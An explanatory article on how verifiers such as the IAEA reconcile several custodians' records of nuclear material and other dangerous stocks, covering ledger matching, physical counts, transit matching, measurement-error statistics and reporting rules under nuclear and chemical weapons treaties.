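# Cross-checkable inventories of dangerous materials and capabilities held by several custodians

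## What an outsider needs in order to check an inventory

A cross-checkable inventory is a set of records, kept by several holders of one dangerous stock, that an outsider can compare with each other, with the objects in the store, and with evidence of past production. Much of the vocabulary comes from the control of uranium and plutonium. The same problem of checking inventories arises for chemical weapons, dangerous pathogens, classified data and, more recently, specialised AI chips and model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model).

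A custodian is an organisation or state that holds part of a stock of dangerous materials or capabilities and keeps its own records of it. The outside verifier holds none of the stock, and compares the custodians' records with one another and with the items. For civil nuclear material, the verifier is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check states' declarations under safeguards agreements. The IAEA has described its role as that of an "objective international auditor".

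The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), a guide for national officials and plant operators, extends the comparison with auditing, using a bank as its example. Vaults and guards keep robbers out but do little against a clerk with a key. Accounts cannot prevent a loss, except by deterring a thief who knows it will show, but in principle they reveal a loss by any route, because the accountant only checks whether the expected sum is there. This works only if nobody has tampered with the accounts, so a large bank has two audits. Its own staff check on the employees, and outside auditors check that the management is not stealing. In the nuclear case, a national authority's checks on its own plants correspond to the internal audit, and the IAEA's checks to the external one.

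### The book and the shelf

Any check of a stock involves two figures. The book inventory is the amount that should be present according to the records, calculated as the opening stock plus additions minus removals. The physical inventory is what people find when they count or measure the stock on a given date. Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same stock and explaining every difference between them.

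A balanced ledger proves very little, because the closing book figure is calculated from the other entries. If a custodian enters a false removal, the closing figure will be false too, but the ledger will still balance. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists false entries like this among the known ways to conceal a diversion. An operator can overstate what left the stock, such as shipments and discards, or understate what came in, such as receipts and production.

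The method for establishing the physical figure depends on the material. Item accounting applies to individually identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums, and mostly involves counting them, reading their labels and checking that they are intact. Bulk accounting applies to liquids, gases, powders and large numbers of small pieces without individual labels, such as fuel pellets. It requires weighing, sampling and analysis, and every measurement carries some error. The IAEA points out that, unlike with money, which has its value printed on it, nobody can ever determine exactly how much uranium a drum of uranium oxide contains.

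### Three custodians and 180 canisters

Items are the simpler case, so suppose three custodians hold a stock of sealed canisters between them. Their ledgers for one accounting period are as follows.

| Custodian | Opening stock | Received | Sent | Closing stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 18 | 0 | 68 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 18 | 20 | 178 |

Every row balances, so an auditor with only one custodian's ledger would find nothing wrong. Yet the total has fallen from 180 to 178, although no custodian reports using up or destroying any canisters. A verifier with all three ledgers can trace the discrepancy to the transfer from A to B, because A records sending 20 canisters and B records receiving 18.

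The records don't show what happened to the two canisters. A may have sent only 18 and kept two off its books, B may have received 20 and hidden two, or the two may have disappeared on the road. A count can narrow this down. If inspectors find 82 canisters in A's store, the two never left, and if they find 70 in B's store, the two arrived. If they find 80 and 68, the canisters are in neither store. They may have been lost on the road, or a custodian may have moved them out before the inspectors came.

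The example assumes that all three custodians closed their books at the same moment. If they didn't, the total can be wrong even when every entry is honest. Suppose all 20 canisters leave A and reach B on 1 July. If A closes its books on 30 June and B on 2 July, A still lists 100 canisters and B already lists 70, so the verifier counts those 20 twice and gets a total of 200. If the dates are swapped, neither closing inventory includes the 20 canisters, and the total is 160.

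All custodians need to list their holdings as of the same cut-off date. The IAEA has operators list what is present at midnight on the day of the inventory, or on one agreed day if the work takes several days. Movements on that day count as having happened before the inventory, and the next period starts at 00.00. Even with a shared date, a load on the road at midnight has left the sender's books but not yet entered the receiver's, so the verifier also has to track goods in transit.

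### Two errors that matching cannot find

Suppose instead that A actually sends 20 canisters and both clerks record 18. A's ledger closes at 82 and B's at 68. With C's 30, the total is still 180, so the verifier cannot detect the wrong entries by comparing the ledgers.

Inspectors count 80 canisters in A's store, where the book lists 82, and 70 in B's store, where the book lists 68. Either count exposes the error, but inspectors need both to explain it, since A's shortage alone looks like a theft. Serial numbers help a great deal, because two numbers still on A's list turn up on B's shelves. Inspectors also have to compare the counts with the books store by store. If they only add up the canisters in all three stores, they get 180, which matches the books because A's shortage and B's surplus cancel out.

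In the other variation, A and B correctly agree on 20, but C declares 30 canisters and holds 35. The extra five have never moved between custodians, so neither A nor B has a record of them to compare with C's ledger. Inspectors who count only what C has declared won't find them either, because C can show them the 30 canisters they ask to see.

A declaration is correct if what it declares is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. C's declaration is correct but omits five canisters. To discover the omission, someone has to search for the canisters or learn from another source that they should exist. For example, if the factory that filled the canisters has records of 185 and the three custodians together declare 180, five are unaccounted for.

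This distinction changed how the IAEA works. For a long time its inspectors concentrated on nuclear material at the sites that states had declared. Then undeclared material and activities were discovered at undeclared locations in some states with comprehensive agreements, which cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen its ability to verify completeness as well as correctness. For states with such agreements, the IAEA now aims to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. An inspector who checks only the declared list cannot meet the last of these aims.

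### Record, item and history

A verifier can check the canisters through three comparisons. He can compare record with record, which requires only the ledgers, or record with item, which requires access to the stores. He can also compare record with history, meaning evidence of how much of the stock was ever made, imported, used or destroyed. The table shows what each comparison would find if the factory's records are accurate.

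| Comparison | A writes 20, B writes 18 | A sends 20, both write 18 | C leaves out five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record with record | A gap of two, in the transfer from A to B | No difference | No difference |
| Record with item | A difference only if the two canisters are still in A's or B's store | 80 against 82 at A, 70 against 68 at B | No difference among the 30 declared |
| Record with history | A total two short, with no sign of where | No difference | A total five short, with no sign of where |

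No row covers all three columns, which is the main reason to use the comparisons together. Each also has weaknesses that don't show up in a simple example. Matching ledgers cannot reveal an error that both ledgers share, or anything that never left one custodian. Counting covers only the places inspectors can enter, on the day they enter them, and counting containers does not verify their contents. The IAEA, for example, mentions that stolen fuel assemblies could be replaced with dummies. Counting is even less effective for data, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place.

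Historical records are probably the weakest of the three on detail. Old production records may be missing, and the custodian under suspicion may well have written them. An honest disposal that went unrecorded thirty years ago leaves the same gap as a hidden store. But historical records are the only evidence at the verifier's desk that can point to canisters no custodian ever listed. The IAEA advises national authorities to hold as much information as possible on nuclear activities that predate their agreements, including surviving accounting and operating records and the past uses of closed facilities.

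### Independent figures

Matching works only if two custodians arrive at their figures separately. If they do not, the verifier has one figure written down twice.

Collusion is the obvious danger. Suppose that A and B write 18 on purpose, so that B ends up with two canisters that appear in nobody's books. B can easily hide its surplus, but A's book lists 82 canisters and its store holds only 80, so A borrows two from C before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors count 82 at A on Monday, the two canisters go back overnight, and on Thursday the inspectors count 30 at C, including the two they already counted at A. The IAEA calls this borrowing, and one of its answers is the simultaneous inspection, in which inspectors visit two or more facilities at the same time or within a short period. If they had visited A and C on the same day, they would have found C two canisters short.

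Copying figures from one ledger to another does the same damage without any bad intent, and it is part of ordinary practice. Under the IAEA's reporting rules, a site that receives nuclear material first records the shipper's weight. If the receiver later measures a different weight, it reports the gap as a shipper/receiver difference, dated to the day it established the new figure. This is a sensible way to keep the two ledgers consistent, but until the receiver has made its own measurement, their agreement is not evidence of how much material is there.

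It therefore matters that each entry shows where its figure came from. The IAEA's report forms use a one-letter code for this. M means that the site measured the material itself, and N means that another site did. T and L mark earlier measurements that the site has already reported and not repeated, T for its own and L for another site's. If both ends of a shipment enter M, a verifier has two measurements to compare, but if the receiving end enters N, the verifier has only the sender's. The code is a rough guide because, according to the IAEA's glossary, a site also enters M when it weighs its uranium but takes the enrichment (the share of fissile isotopes, which determines how useful the uranium is for a weapon) from the shipper's papers.

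A verifier's own paperwork can mislead in the same way. Twice a year the IAEA sends each state with a comprehensive agreement a statement of its book inventory for each area. The agency compiles these statements from the state's own reports so that national officials can check them against their own accounts. According to the glossary, the statements do not imply any verification of the figures, so they are not independent confirmation of the state's inventory.

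Independence is also a matter of degree. Two plants that answer to the same government have more opportunity to agree on a story than a buyer and a seller in rival states do. The IAEA makes some allowance for this when it sets the amount of routine inspection at a plant. It considers, among other things, how far the operator is functionally independent of the national accounting system and how far the nuclear activities involved depend on those of other countries.

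### When the figures disagree

A discrepancy shows that two records disagree, or that a record disagrees with what an inspector saw, but not why. A clerk may have written 18 instead of 20. Someone may have lost or stolen two canisters, or a custodian may be concealing them. Where material is stored in bulk, the scales may have been slightly off. The verifier has to work through these explanations, starting with the most mundane, before accusing anybody.

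A difference between book and physical inventory is more alarming when the stock consists of items than when it is material being processed. According to *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear sites, a site that holds only items should have a difference of zero. Anything else is a serious problem, because either an item is missing or the bookkeeping is inadequate. At a plant that processes material, some difference is normal, in either direction, because of measurement error, recording mistakes and material that stays in the equipment. The nuclear field calls the difference between book and physical inventory "material unaccounted for". The IAEA says that it is an estimate of how much might have been available to divert, and is not in itself a sign of diversion.

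The reverse mistake is easier to make and arguably worse. The NRC warns that a difference within the measurement error, or even a difference of zero, is not evidence that nothing was stolen. A small error can offset a small theft, much as the shortage at A offset the surplus at B.

A surplus also deserves as much attention as a shortage. B's two extra canisters meant that a record somewhere was wrong. The NRC requires an investigation of any difference beyond the set limits, whether positive or negative. If a search finds no innocent cause for a discrepancy, the IAEA may determine that declared material is unaccountably missing.

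## The legal duty to keep records and report them

A verifier will struggle to compare ledgers that custodians design themselves, because one plant may count drums while another records kilograms. Every custodian therefore has to follow common rules on what to record, in which units, by what date and for whom. For civil nuclear material, a treaty and several layers of rules beneath it set these requirements.

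The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The terms come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* puts these terms into a template with blanks for the state's name, so most states take on nearly identical duties. The technical detail is in "subsidiary arrangements", which the IAEA and the state can change without amending the agreement. Code 10 of these arrangements specifies the reports field by field.

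Each state must run a national accounting system built on material balance areas, which are bounded areas where the operator records every transfer in or out and periodically measures the stock. According to the IAEA's accounting handbook, operators report material that crosses a boundary but not material that moves within an area, so the boundaries determine what the IAEA sees. Most plants form a single area, while large and complicated ones may have several.

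### One fuel assembly, from the ledger to Vienna

Suppose that a fuel plant sends one fresh fuel assembly to a reactor in the same country on 20 March. The assembly contains 450 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, so 18 kg of it is the fissile isotope uranium-235.

The plant enters the assembly in its ledger as a batch, meaning a portion of material that it handles as one unit for accounting and describes with one set of measurements. The entry identifies the batch and gives its weights, the date, and the areas it is moving from and to. The plant also keeps operating records, including instrument calibrations, sample analyses and estimates of error, so an inspector can trace the 450 kg back to the original measurements. It must keep both kinds of record for at least five years.

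The plant then reports the shipment to the national authority, which puts the entry into the Code 10 format and sends it to Vienna. The IAEA identifies the entry by an area code, a report number and a line number, but the plant's own ledger often lacks the line number. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Provision of Information to the IAEA* (2016) explains that the national system has to be able to connect each numbered entry with the plant's record. Otherwise an inspector with the report could not find the matching ledger entry.

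The state has thirty days from the end of the month to send the report. It can report a shipment made on 1 March as late as 30 April, so the IAEA may not hear of it for sixty days. That is slow if the aim is to catch a diversion early. Operators at some plants therefore also deposit data in an electronic mailbox, in some cases daily, and cannot change or remove the data afterwards. Inspectors who arrive at short notice can compare the latest entries with what they find.

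The reactor reports the same assembly as a receipt. It names the fuel plant as the shipper and gives the plant's batch name, or writes "UNKNOWN" if it doesn't have the name. The IAEA now has two entries for one event, although both came through the same national authority.

If the reactor were abroad, the two entries would come from different governments. Both states would also have to notify the IAEA of larger transfers in advance. The exporter would normally do so two weeks before packing begins, and the importer by the time it takes responsibility for the material. The threshold is one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material that is more useful for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the figure is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment. The assembly counts as 450 × 0.04², or 0.72 effective kilograms,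 and can travel without advance notice. If a second assembly goes to the same state within three months, the total is 1.44 and the exporter has to notify the IAEA. Adding shipments together prevents exporters from avoiding the rule by splitting a consignment.

### What the three reports contain

The entry for the assembly goes into an inventory change report, which lists each increase or decrease in an area, batch by batch. A physical inventory listing records the batches the operator found in the area at the stocktaking. A material balance report combines the two for the whole period. It lists the opening physical inventory, the total for each kind of increase and decrease, the closing book inventory, any shipper/receiver differences, the closing physical inventory and, on the last line, the material unaccounted for. The state must send the material balance report, with the listing attached,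 within thirty days of the stocktaking.

Suppose the reactor opens the period with 100 such assemblies, receives 40 and discharges none. Its change reports should show 40 receipts, its listing 140 batches and its balance report 63,000 kg of uranium. If the operator forgets to report one receipt, the book figure is 62,550 kg, the listing still adds up to 63,000 kg, and the balance shows a surplus of 450 kg. The verifier can then look for the assembly that is missing from the change reports.

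Two rules make omissions easier to notice. A state numbers all reports for an area in one consecutive series, whatever their type, so a missing report leaves a gap in the numbering. It must also submit an inventory listing and a balance report even when an area is empty, because otherwise the IAEA could not tell whether the area was empty or the operator had failed to report.

A verifier also has to know the conventions used in the accounts. An operating reactor burns uranium and produces plutonium continuously, but its operator reports these changes only when the fuel is removed from the core or within a specified time afterwards. Until then, the book inventory shows the fuel's composition when it was loaded.

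### Codes, units and names

The IAEA's *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017), the model version of Code 10, gives a two-letter code for every kind of change. The fuel plant reports shipping its assembly as SD (domestic shipment), and the reactor reports receiving it as RD (domestic receipt). Exports are coded SF and imports RF. Among the codes for losses, LN means that a nuclear reaction consumed the material, LD that the operator measured it and threw it away, and LA that an accident destroyed or scattered it. Without these codes, a verifier reading "2 kg removed" would not know whether to look for reactor data, waste measurements or an accident report.

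States must also use fixed units, reporting plutonium and enriched uranium in grams, but natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium in kilograms. Recording material in the wrong category can therefore upset two balances. In one case in the IAEA's 2016 guide, a stocktaking found a large and unexpected amount of unaccounted-for material. The change reports helped trace the discrepancy to a shipment of natural uranium fuel that someone had recorded as low-enriched.

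The IAEA gives states software that catches wrong formats and obviously impossible entries before they send a report, but the software cannot catch a plausible wrong number. An IAEA guide accidentally includes an example of such an error. Its sample entry for a receipt of irradiated fuel gives 163,257 grams of enriched uranium in the form, but 163,275 grams in the line of data that is supposed to reproduce it. Both numbers are valid entries, so the error can be found only by comparing the two records.

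Batch names are a weaker part of the system. The model code requires a name to be unique only within one area and for transactions on one date. The older reporting format, designed around the punched cards of the early 1970s, allows eight characters, and the newer one allows sixteen. A receiver using the older format may therefore have to shorten the sender's batch name. If one state reports in Cyrillic and its trading partner in Latin letters, somebody has to match the names by hand. The guide also warns against using a shipping container's number as a batch name, since another plant may later use the same container.

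Two entries with the same code may rest on evidence of different quality. Operators mark the plutonium in used reactor fuel with M, the code for "measured", although they calculate the amount from the reactor's operating data and nobody has physically measured it.

### Correcting a report

A reporting duty needs a way to correct honest mistakes without letting dishonest custodians hide what they first reported. Under Code 10, a state submits a new entry marked as a correction, addition or deletion, with the number of the report and line that it changes. The original stays on file. The guide recommends that the national system preserve the whole chain of corrections back to the plant's documents.

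Corrections have no deadline, so a state can meet the thirty-day limit with a poor report and correct it months later. The IAEA's half-yearly statement to the state does show how long each change took, so a habit of doing this is at least visible.

Corrections can also create discrepancies. The IAEA applies a correction to the date of the original event, whereas some states and plants apply it on the day they make it. If a plant records a February shipment as 100 kg and corrects it to 105 kg in July, the two methods give different book figures for the months between. The half-yearly statement lists the reports the IAEA has included, so the national authority can work out whether a difference comes from timing or from something more serious.

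### Access and default

The standard agreement allows IAEA inspectors to check a state's reports by examining its records, making their own measurements, taking samples and, where the subsidiary arrangements provide for it, applying seals. On routine inspections, however, they can enter only agreed "strategic points". The IAEA usually gives a day's or a week's notice, depending on the material, but it can make some routine inspections unannounced.

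If the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate, it may ask for a special inspection, which can go beyond the agreed points. It must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If the state refuses, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states, can declare the access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it without delay.

The agreement requires a state that suspects a loss above an agreed limit to send a special report "without delay". The IAEA's guide puts this at 72 hours.

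The clause on default places much of the burden on the state. The Board may report a state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly if the IAEA "is not able to verify" that no material was diverted, even if the Board has not found that any was. The state cannot take that finding to arbitration, but the Board must first give it every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. A custodian with chaotic records can therefore end up in the same position as one that is hiding something, which seems right for a system that depends on records. The IAEA cannot fine anybody or shut a plant, however, and what happens after a referral depends on governments.

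### A national database and a disarmament treaty

In the United States, the government can impose the duty directly on the custodian. The NRC requires every licensee to keep records of the receipt, inventory, transfer and disposal of all special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) in its possession, however acquired. Licensees report to a national database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS). They use Form 741 for transactions, Form 742 for the material balance and Form 742C for the physical inventory. These correspond roughly to the IAEA's three reports.

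The sender and the receiver each file a Form 741 for amounts of a gram or more. Both reports give the same site codes and transaction number, which makes them much easier to pair than batch names alone would. The NRC inspects the larger programmes once or twice a year and can fine a licensee or suspend or revoke its licence. Part 75 of the NRC's regulations separately applies the IAEA's reporting terms to American plants under the US agreement with the agency. A national database is less able to account for material that has left the country, and US agencies could not fully reconcile their records of exported uranium.

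The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a different purpose, because its members must destroy their weapons. Under Article III, a state that joins has thirty days to declare any chemical weapons it has, with their locations, total quantity and a detailed inventory. It must also declare any production facilities it has had since 1 January 1946, and any chemical weapons it has sent or received since then. It must declare these transfers if they exceeded one tonne of a chemical per year, and give the countries involved and the dates. For transfers before 1970, a state with incomplete records may declare what it still knows and explain the gaps. If both countries in a transfer have joined, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague receives two accounts of the same shipment. The INFCIRC/153 reports do not cover past transfers, since they start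 with the stock on the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect.

The Convention also covers chemicals with civilian uses, which it sorts into three schedules. The sending and receiving states must both notify the OPCW thirty days before any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical, such as the nerve agent sarin. For the more widely traded chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3, they report yearly import and export totals for each partner country. Suppose one state reports exports of 300 tonnes and the other reports imports of 280. The OPCW can see the 20-tonne difference but cannot trace it to a shipment, because neither state has declared individual shipments.

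### The clauses a workable duty needs

The three designs differ in detail, but a verifier needs the same eight things from each of them.

| Clause | IAEA agreement | US licensees | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and threshold | All peaceful nuclear material once it is pure enough for fuel or enrichment; small amounts exempt on request | All special nuclear material held; transaction reports from one gram | All chemical weapons; thresholds for civilian chemicals vary by schedule |
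| Unique identifiers | Batch name, unique within one area on one date | Site codes and a transaction number | Standard chemical names and registry numbers, but no batch numbers for trade |
| Cut-off date | Midnight on the day of the stocktaking | Date of the physical inventory | Date of joining for weapons; calendar year for civilian chemicals |
| Reports from both sides | Yes, by batch | Yes, by transaction | By transfer for Schedule 1; by yearly total for Schedules 2 and 3 |
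| Retention | At least five years | Set by regulation for each type of record | Left to national law |
| Corrections | Must cite the original entry; no deadline | Corrected forms | Answers to requests for clarification within ten days |
| Access | Routine visits to agreed points; special inspections after consultation | Routine inspections, and extra ones after an incident | Routine visits to declared sites; challenge inspections elsewhere |
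| Default | Report to the UN Security Council | Fines or loss of licence | Loss of treaty rights; referral to the UN |

The requirement that both sides report is the most important of these clauses, because it allows one custodian's record to be checked against another's. A short retention period has little effect on this year's balance but makes past production much harder to reconstruct later. Five years is very short for material that stays dangerous for centuries, and a state that wants others to believe its account of the past would be wise to keep far more than the agreement requires.

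Thresholds based on mass suit uranium and bulk chemicals. They make much less sense for pathogens, which someone can regrow from a tiny sample, or for model weights, since a single copy is enough to run the model.

### Cost, secrecy and sovereignty

Custodians have reasonable objections to these duties, the first of which is cost. Under the standard agreement, an IAEA member and the agency each pay their own expenses, and the agency pays for any extra measurements or samples that its inspectors request. The agency must also use the state's accounting system as far as possible and avoid duplicating its work. At the state's request, the agency exempts small amounts from safeguards, up to a national total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium. Low-enriched uranium counts toward that total as five times its weight times the square of its enrichment, so a state could exempt up to 125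 kg at 4%, which is too little to cover the assembly in the example.

INFCIRC/153 also limits routine inspections. A site with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one a year. For a larger plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the inventory or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. The maximum for these plants is never below 450 person-days. A plant with 900 kg of plutonium could receive up to 900 person-days of inspection, and one with four times as much could receive up to 1,800. The square root keeps inspection costs down at large plants, but it also means less inspection per kilogram at the plants with the most material to steal.

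Secrecy is a harder objection, because the records reveal how a plant works. The IAEA is allowed to ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state can keep sensitive design documents on its own premises and have the IAEA read them there. The state can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors check what goes in and comes out without following each step inside.

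The IAEA may not pass one state's information to another, and it needs the consent of the states concerned to publish even summaries. Rival custodians therefore don't have to show each other their records, which probably makes them more willing to report, but everybody else has to trust the IAEA's comparison of those records. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly has a confidentiality annex and requires the OPCW to request only the data it needs.

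The IAEA system makes several concessions to national sovereignty. Governments, not plants, submit the reports. They can reject individual inspectors and have their own officials accompany the rest, although the IAEA's Board may take up repeated refusals that impede inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, and the inspected state cannot refuse. However, that state can limit inspectors' access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote.

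The nuclear rules make their largest exception for military secrecy. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine fuel. It must tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the material and promise not to make explosives from it, but the IAEA has no right to classified knowledge of the activity. While that use lasts, the agency cannot check the figure in its books.

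The five nuclear-armed states the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) do not have to accept safeguards, but they have made voluntary agreements under which they decide which civilian sites the IAEA may choose from. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no members special treatment, so the United States and Russia also had to declare their stocks.

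The nuclear exemption also weakens the records of states that do report. When a reporting state exports material to a country where it will not be under safeguards, the receiving country may have no duty to file a matching report. Under INFCIRC/153, the exporter is to arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer to the IAEA within three months of accepting responsibility for the material. The confirmation shows that the recipient acknowledges the transfer, but the IAEA keeps no running account of the material after that.

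## Matching the sender's record against the receiver's

The IAEA pairs each reported shipment of nuclear material with a reported receipt, a process it calls transit matching. If a shipment has no matching receipt, the material may have disappeared on the way, so someone has to explain the discrepancy, even if the cause is a typing error.

### How the IAEA pairs two entries

Software first tries to match the two records. Whether it succeeds depends on details such as the codes for the sending and receiving sites, the batch name, the quantities and the code that describes the material. For the fuel assembly with 450 kg of uranium from the previous section, the software can easily match the entries if the fuel plant and the reactor both report the same batch name and 450 kg. If the reactor instead writes "UNKNOWN" for the batch name and reports 449 kg, the software may find no match for either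 entry.

IAEA staff then review the remaining unmatched transfers by hand. If they cannot resolve a case, the agency asks the states involved, listing unmatched transfers in a quarterly communication on imports and in its half-yearly statements. The national authority checks with the plant and either explains the entry or sends a correction. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, urges states not to accept unmatched transfers that stay open for months, years or even decades, because they get harder to resolve with time.

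According to the Oak Ridge report, as of 2016 the IAEA was receiving reports of about 900,000 transactions a year, of which about 500,000 were transfers within or between states. Its software matched about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones. If, for example, one transfer in ten was foreign, the software would have left 22,500 domestic and 37,500 foreign transfers unmatched. Staff can still pair these entries by hand, so an unmatched transfer does not mean that material went missing.

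### Why foreign transfers are harder

Both entries for a domestic transfer pass through one national authority, which can make its plants use the same codes and can query an odd entry before sending it to the IAEA. A foreign transfer involves two authorities, which often use different software and reporting formats, and neither sees the other's entry.

Better software cannot fix the gaps in nuclear-armed states' reporting of transfers. *Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (Gilligan, Oakberg and Whitaker, 2014) notes that these states report their transfers voluntarily. One side may therefore report a transfer that the other does not. The voluntary reports also omit some of the fields that Code 10 requires, so the software may fail to match two entries for the same transfer.

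Some mismatches arise from ordinary mishaps. At a meeting at Oak Ridge in February 2016, officials worked through problems facing a fictional state called Neptune. In one, Neptune reports an export and the IAEA replies that the code given for the foreign recipient belongs to a decommissioned plant. In another, Neptune reports an export, but the ship has mechanical trouble and returns without delivering the material. Unless Neptune corrects that report, the IAEA will have a record of an export with no matching receipt, even though no material was lost or stolen.

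Gilligan and colleagues blame failed matches more on inaccurate reports than on late ones. Most of their proposed remedies are modest. States should train the people who write the reports, use one set of material codes at all their plants, and give the IAEA an email address for queries that stays the same when staff change. The IAEA could tell states why each match failed, and could publish the number of unmatched transfers by country to embarrass the worst performers. The advice comes from a two-day meeting of ten invited participants from the United States, Canada, Japan, the IAEA and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community, which handles nuclear accounting for the European Union). It is sensible enough, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much each step would raise the matching rate.

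Two of the proposals would raise the matching rate but weaken it as evidence. National authorities would match their own domestic transfers before reporting them, and trading partners would confirm receipts directly with each other. Honest states would catch their typing errors sooner, but the IAEA would no longer see some discrepancies, and two states that wanted to agree on a false figure would have a convenient way to do so. A high matching rate is therefore better evidence that the records are consistent than that the material arrived intact.

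### Booking the sender's figure first

The IAEA requires a receiver to record the shipper's weight first and compare it with its own figure later. This is because the receiver can check the containers against the shipping papers and confirm almost at once that the batch arrived, but finding out how much material is in it may require weighing, sampling and laboratory analysis, which take longer.

Two laboratories rarely get exactly the same result, so if every receiver reported its own measurement as the receipt, the quantities would nearly always differ slightly, and the software could not easily tell these differences from real mismatches. When the receiver copies the shipper's figure, the two entries match and the IAEA knows that the receiver has accepted the batch.

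Suppose a plant ships low-enriched uranium containing 10.00 kg of uranium-235. The receiver records 10.00 kg on arrival. Its own measurements later give 9.90 kg, so it reports a shipper/receiver difference of 0.10 kg and lowers its book inventory to 9.90 kg.

### How large a difference matters

Whether 0.10 kg is worth worrying about depends on how good the measurements are. Suppose the shipper's figure has a standard error (the typical size of its measurement error) of 0.03 kg, and the receiver's has one of 0.04 kg. If the two errors are independent, their squares add up, and the standard error of the difference is

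√(0.03² + 0.04²) = √0.0025 = 0.05 kg.

The difference of 0.10 kg is therefore two standard errors. From ordinary measurement error alone, about one shipment in 22 would show a difference at least this large in either direction. Even if nothing is stolen, a plant that receives 200 such shipments a year should expect about nine such differences.

*Uncertain to Unambiguous* (Coleman, 2023) describes how a plant handles these differences. Coleman, who works for the nuclear fuel manufacturer Westinghouse, sets the limit at two standard errors, so the example is exactly at that limit. US rules for plants with low-enriched uranium require the operator to resolve a difference for a whole shipment if it is statistically significant and also exceeds 500 grams of uranium-235, well above the example's 100 grams. Coleman's plant nevertheless investigates any batch that exceeds the statistical limit, and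 puts most of its effort into the largest risks. It reports a confirmed loss of any size to the NRC.

The limit allows only for ordinary measurement error, so a larger difference needs another explanation. The operator can compare the weights container by container. It can also calculate how much of the difference comes from the net weight, the proportion of uranium in the material and the enrichment. A cylinder that is too light may have lost material in transit. If the weights agree but the enrichment figures do not, an error at one of the laboratories is more likely.

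A receiver that only weighs its deliveries will miss consistent errors in the shipper's laboratory analysis. If the shipper's results are always slightly high, the receiver copies the error into its own accounts with every delivery. Measuring everything is expensive, so Coleman recommends that these receivers pick at least 15 batches at random in each accounting period and analyse them fully.

He also suggests a second test, for plants outside the United States, that reverses the burden of proof. The plant decides in advance what size of loss would matter and holds a delivery until it can show that the loss is smaller. Suppose it chooses 0.15 kg. To be reasonably confident that the true difference is below 0.15 kg, it subtracts two standard errors, or 0.10 kg, and releases only deliveries with a measured difference below 0.05 kg. The delivery in the example, which was borderline under the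 first test, clearly fails this one.

The two tests also give operators different incentives. If the combined standard error doubles to 0.10 kg, the limit in the first test rises to 0.20 kg, making it more lenient. In the second test, the release limit falls below zero, so the plant would have to hold even a delivery that matched the shipper's figure exactly. A verifier has good reason to prefer the second test because the first favours operators with imprecise scales. However, under the second test the plant must hold many deliveries whenever the measurements are not precise enough for the chosen threshold.

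Neither test is good at detecting small losses that recur. If each of 20 deliveries is 0.05 kg short, each difference is only one standard error and goes unnoticed, but the total shortage is 1.00 kg. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22 kg, so the total shortage is about four and a half standard errors. Coleman therefore keeps running totals for each shipper and for all shippers combined. He cautions that these totals are almost never zero, because small biases between plants are normal. The trend shows that two plants' measurements persistently differ, but someone still has to investigate whether the cause is a faulty scale or theft.

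### American uranium abroad

Matching records batch by batch works while somebody is watching each transfer. Reconciling them decades later is much harder, as the United States found when it tried to locate the highly enriched uranium it had exported for civilian purposes such as research reactors. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235 and is usable in a nuclear weapon.

In 1992 Congress ordered the NRC to report within 90 days where this uranium was and what had become of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the records of that exercise. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) reports that the NRC and other agencies verified the location of 1,160 kg of an estimated 17,500 kg still overseas in January 1993. US estimates matched the partners' own in 22 cases and differed in 6, and the partners did not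 answer in time in 8 more.

The records matched in 22 of 36 cases, but the verified amount was less than 7% of the uranium, so the largest holdings were presumably among the other 14. The remaining 16,340 kg was unverified, which does not mean it was missing. The NRC reported that efforts to reconcile the differences were under way, and that a thorough reconciliation could take several more months if Euratom agreed to take part. GAO found no sign that anyone had finished the work in the following 18 years.

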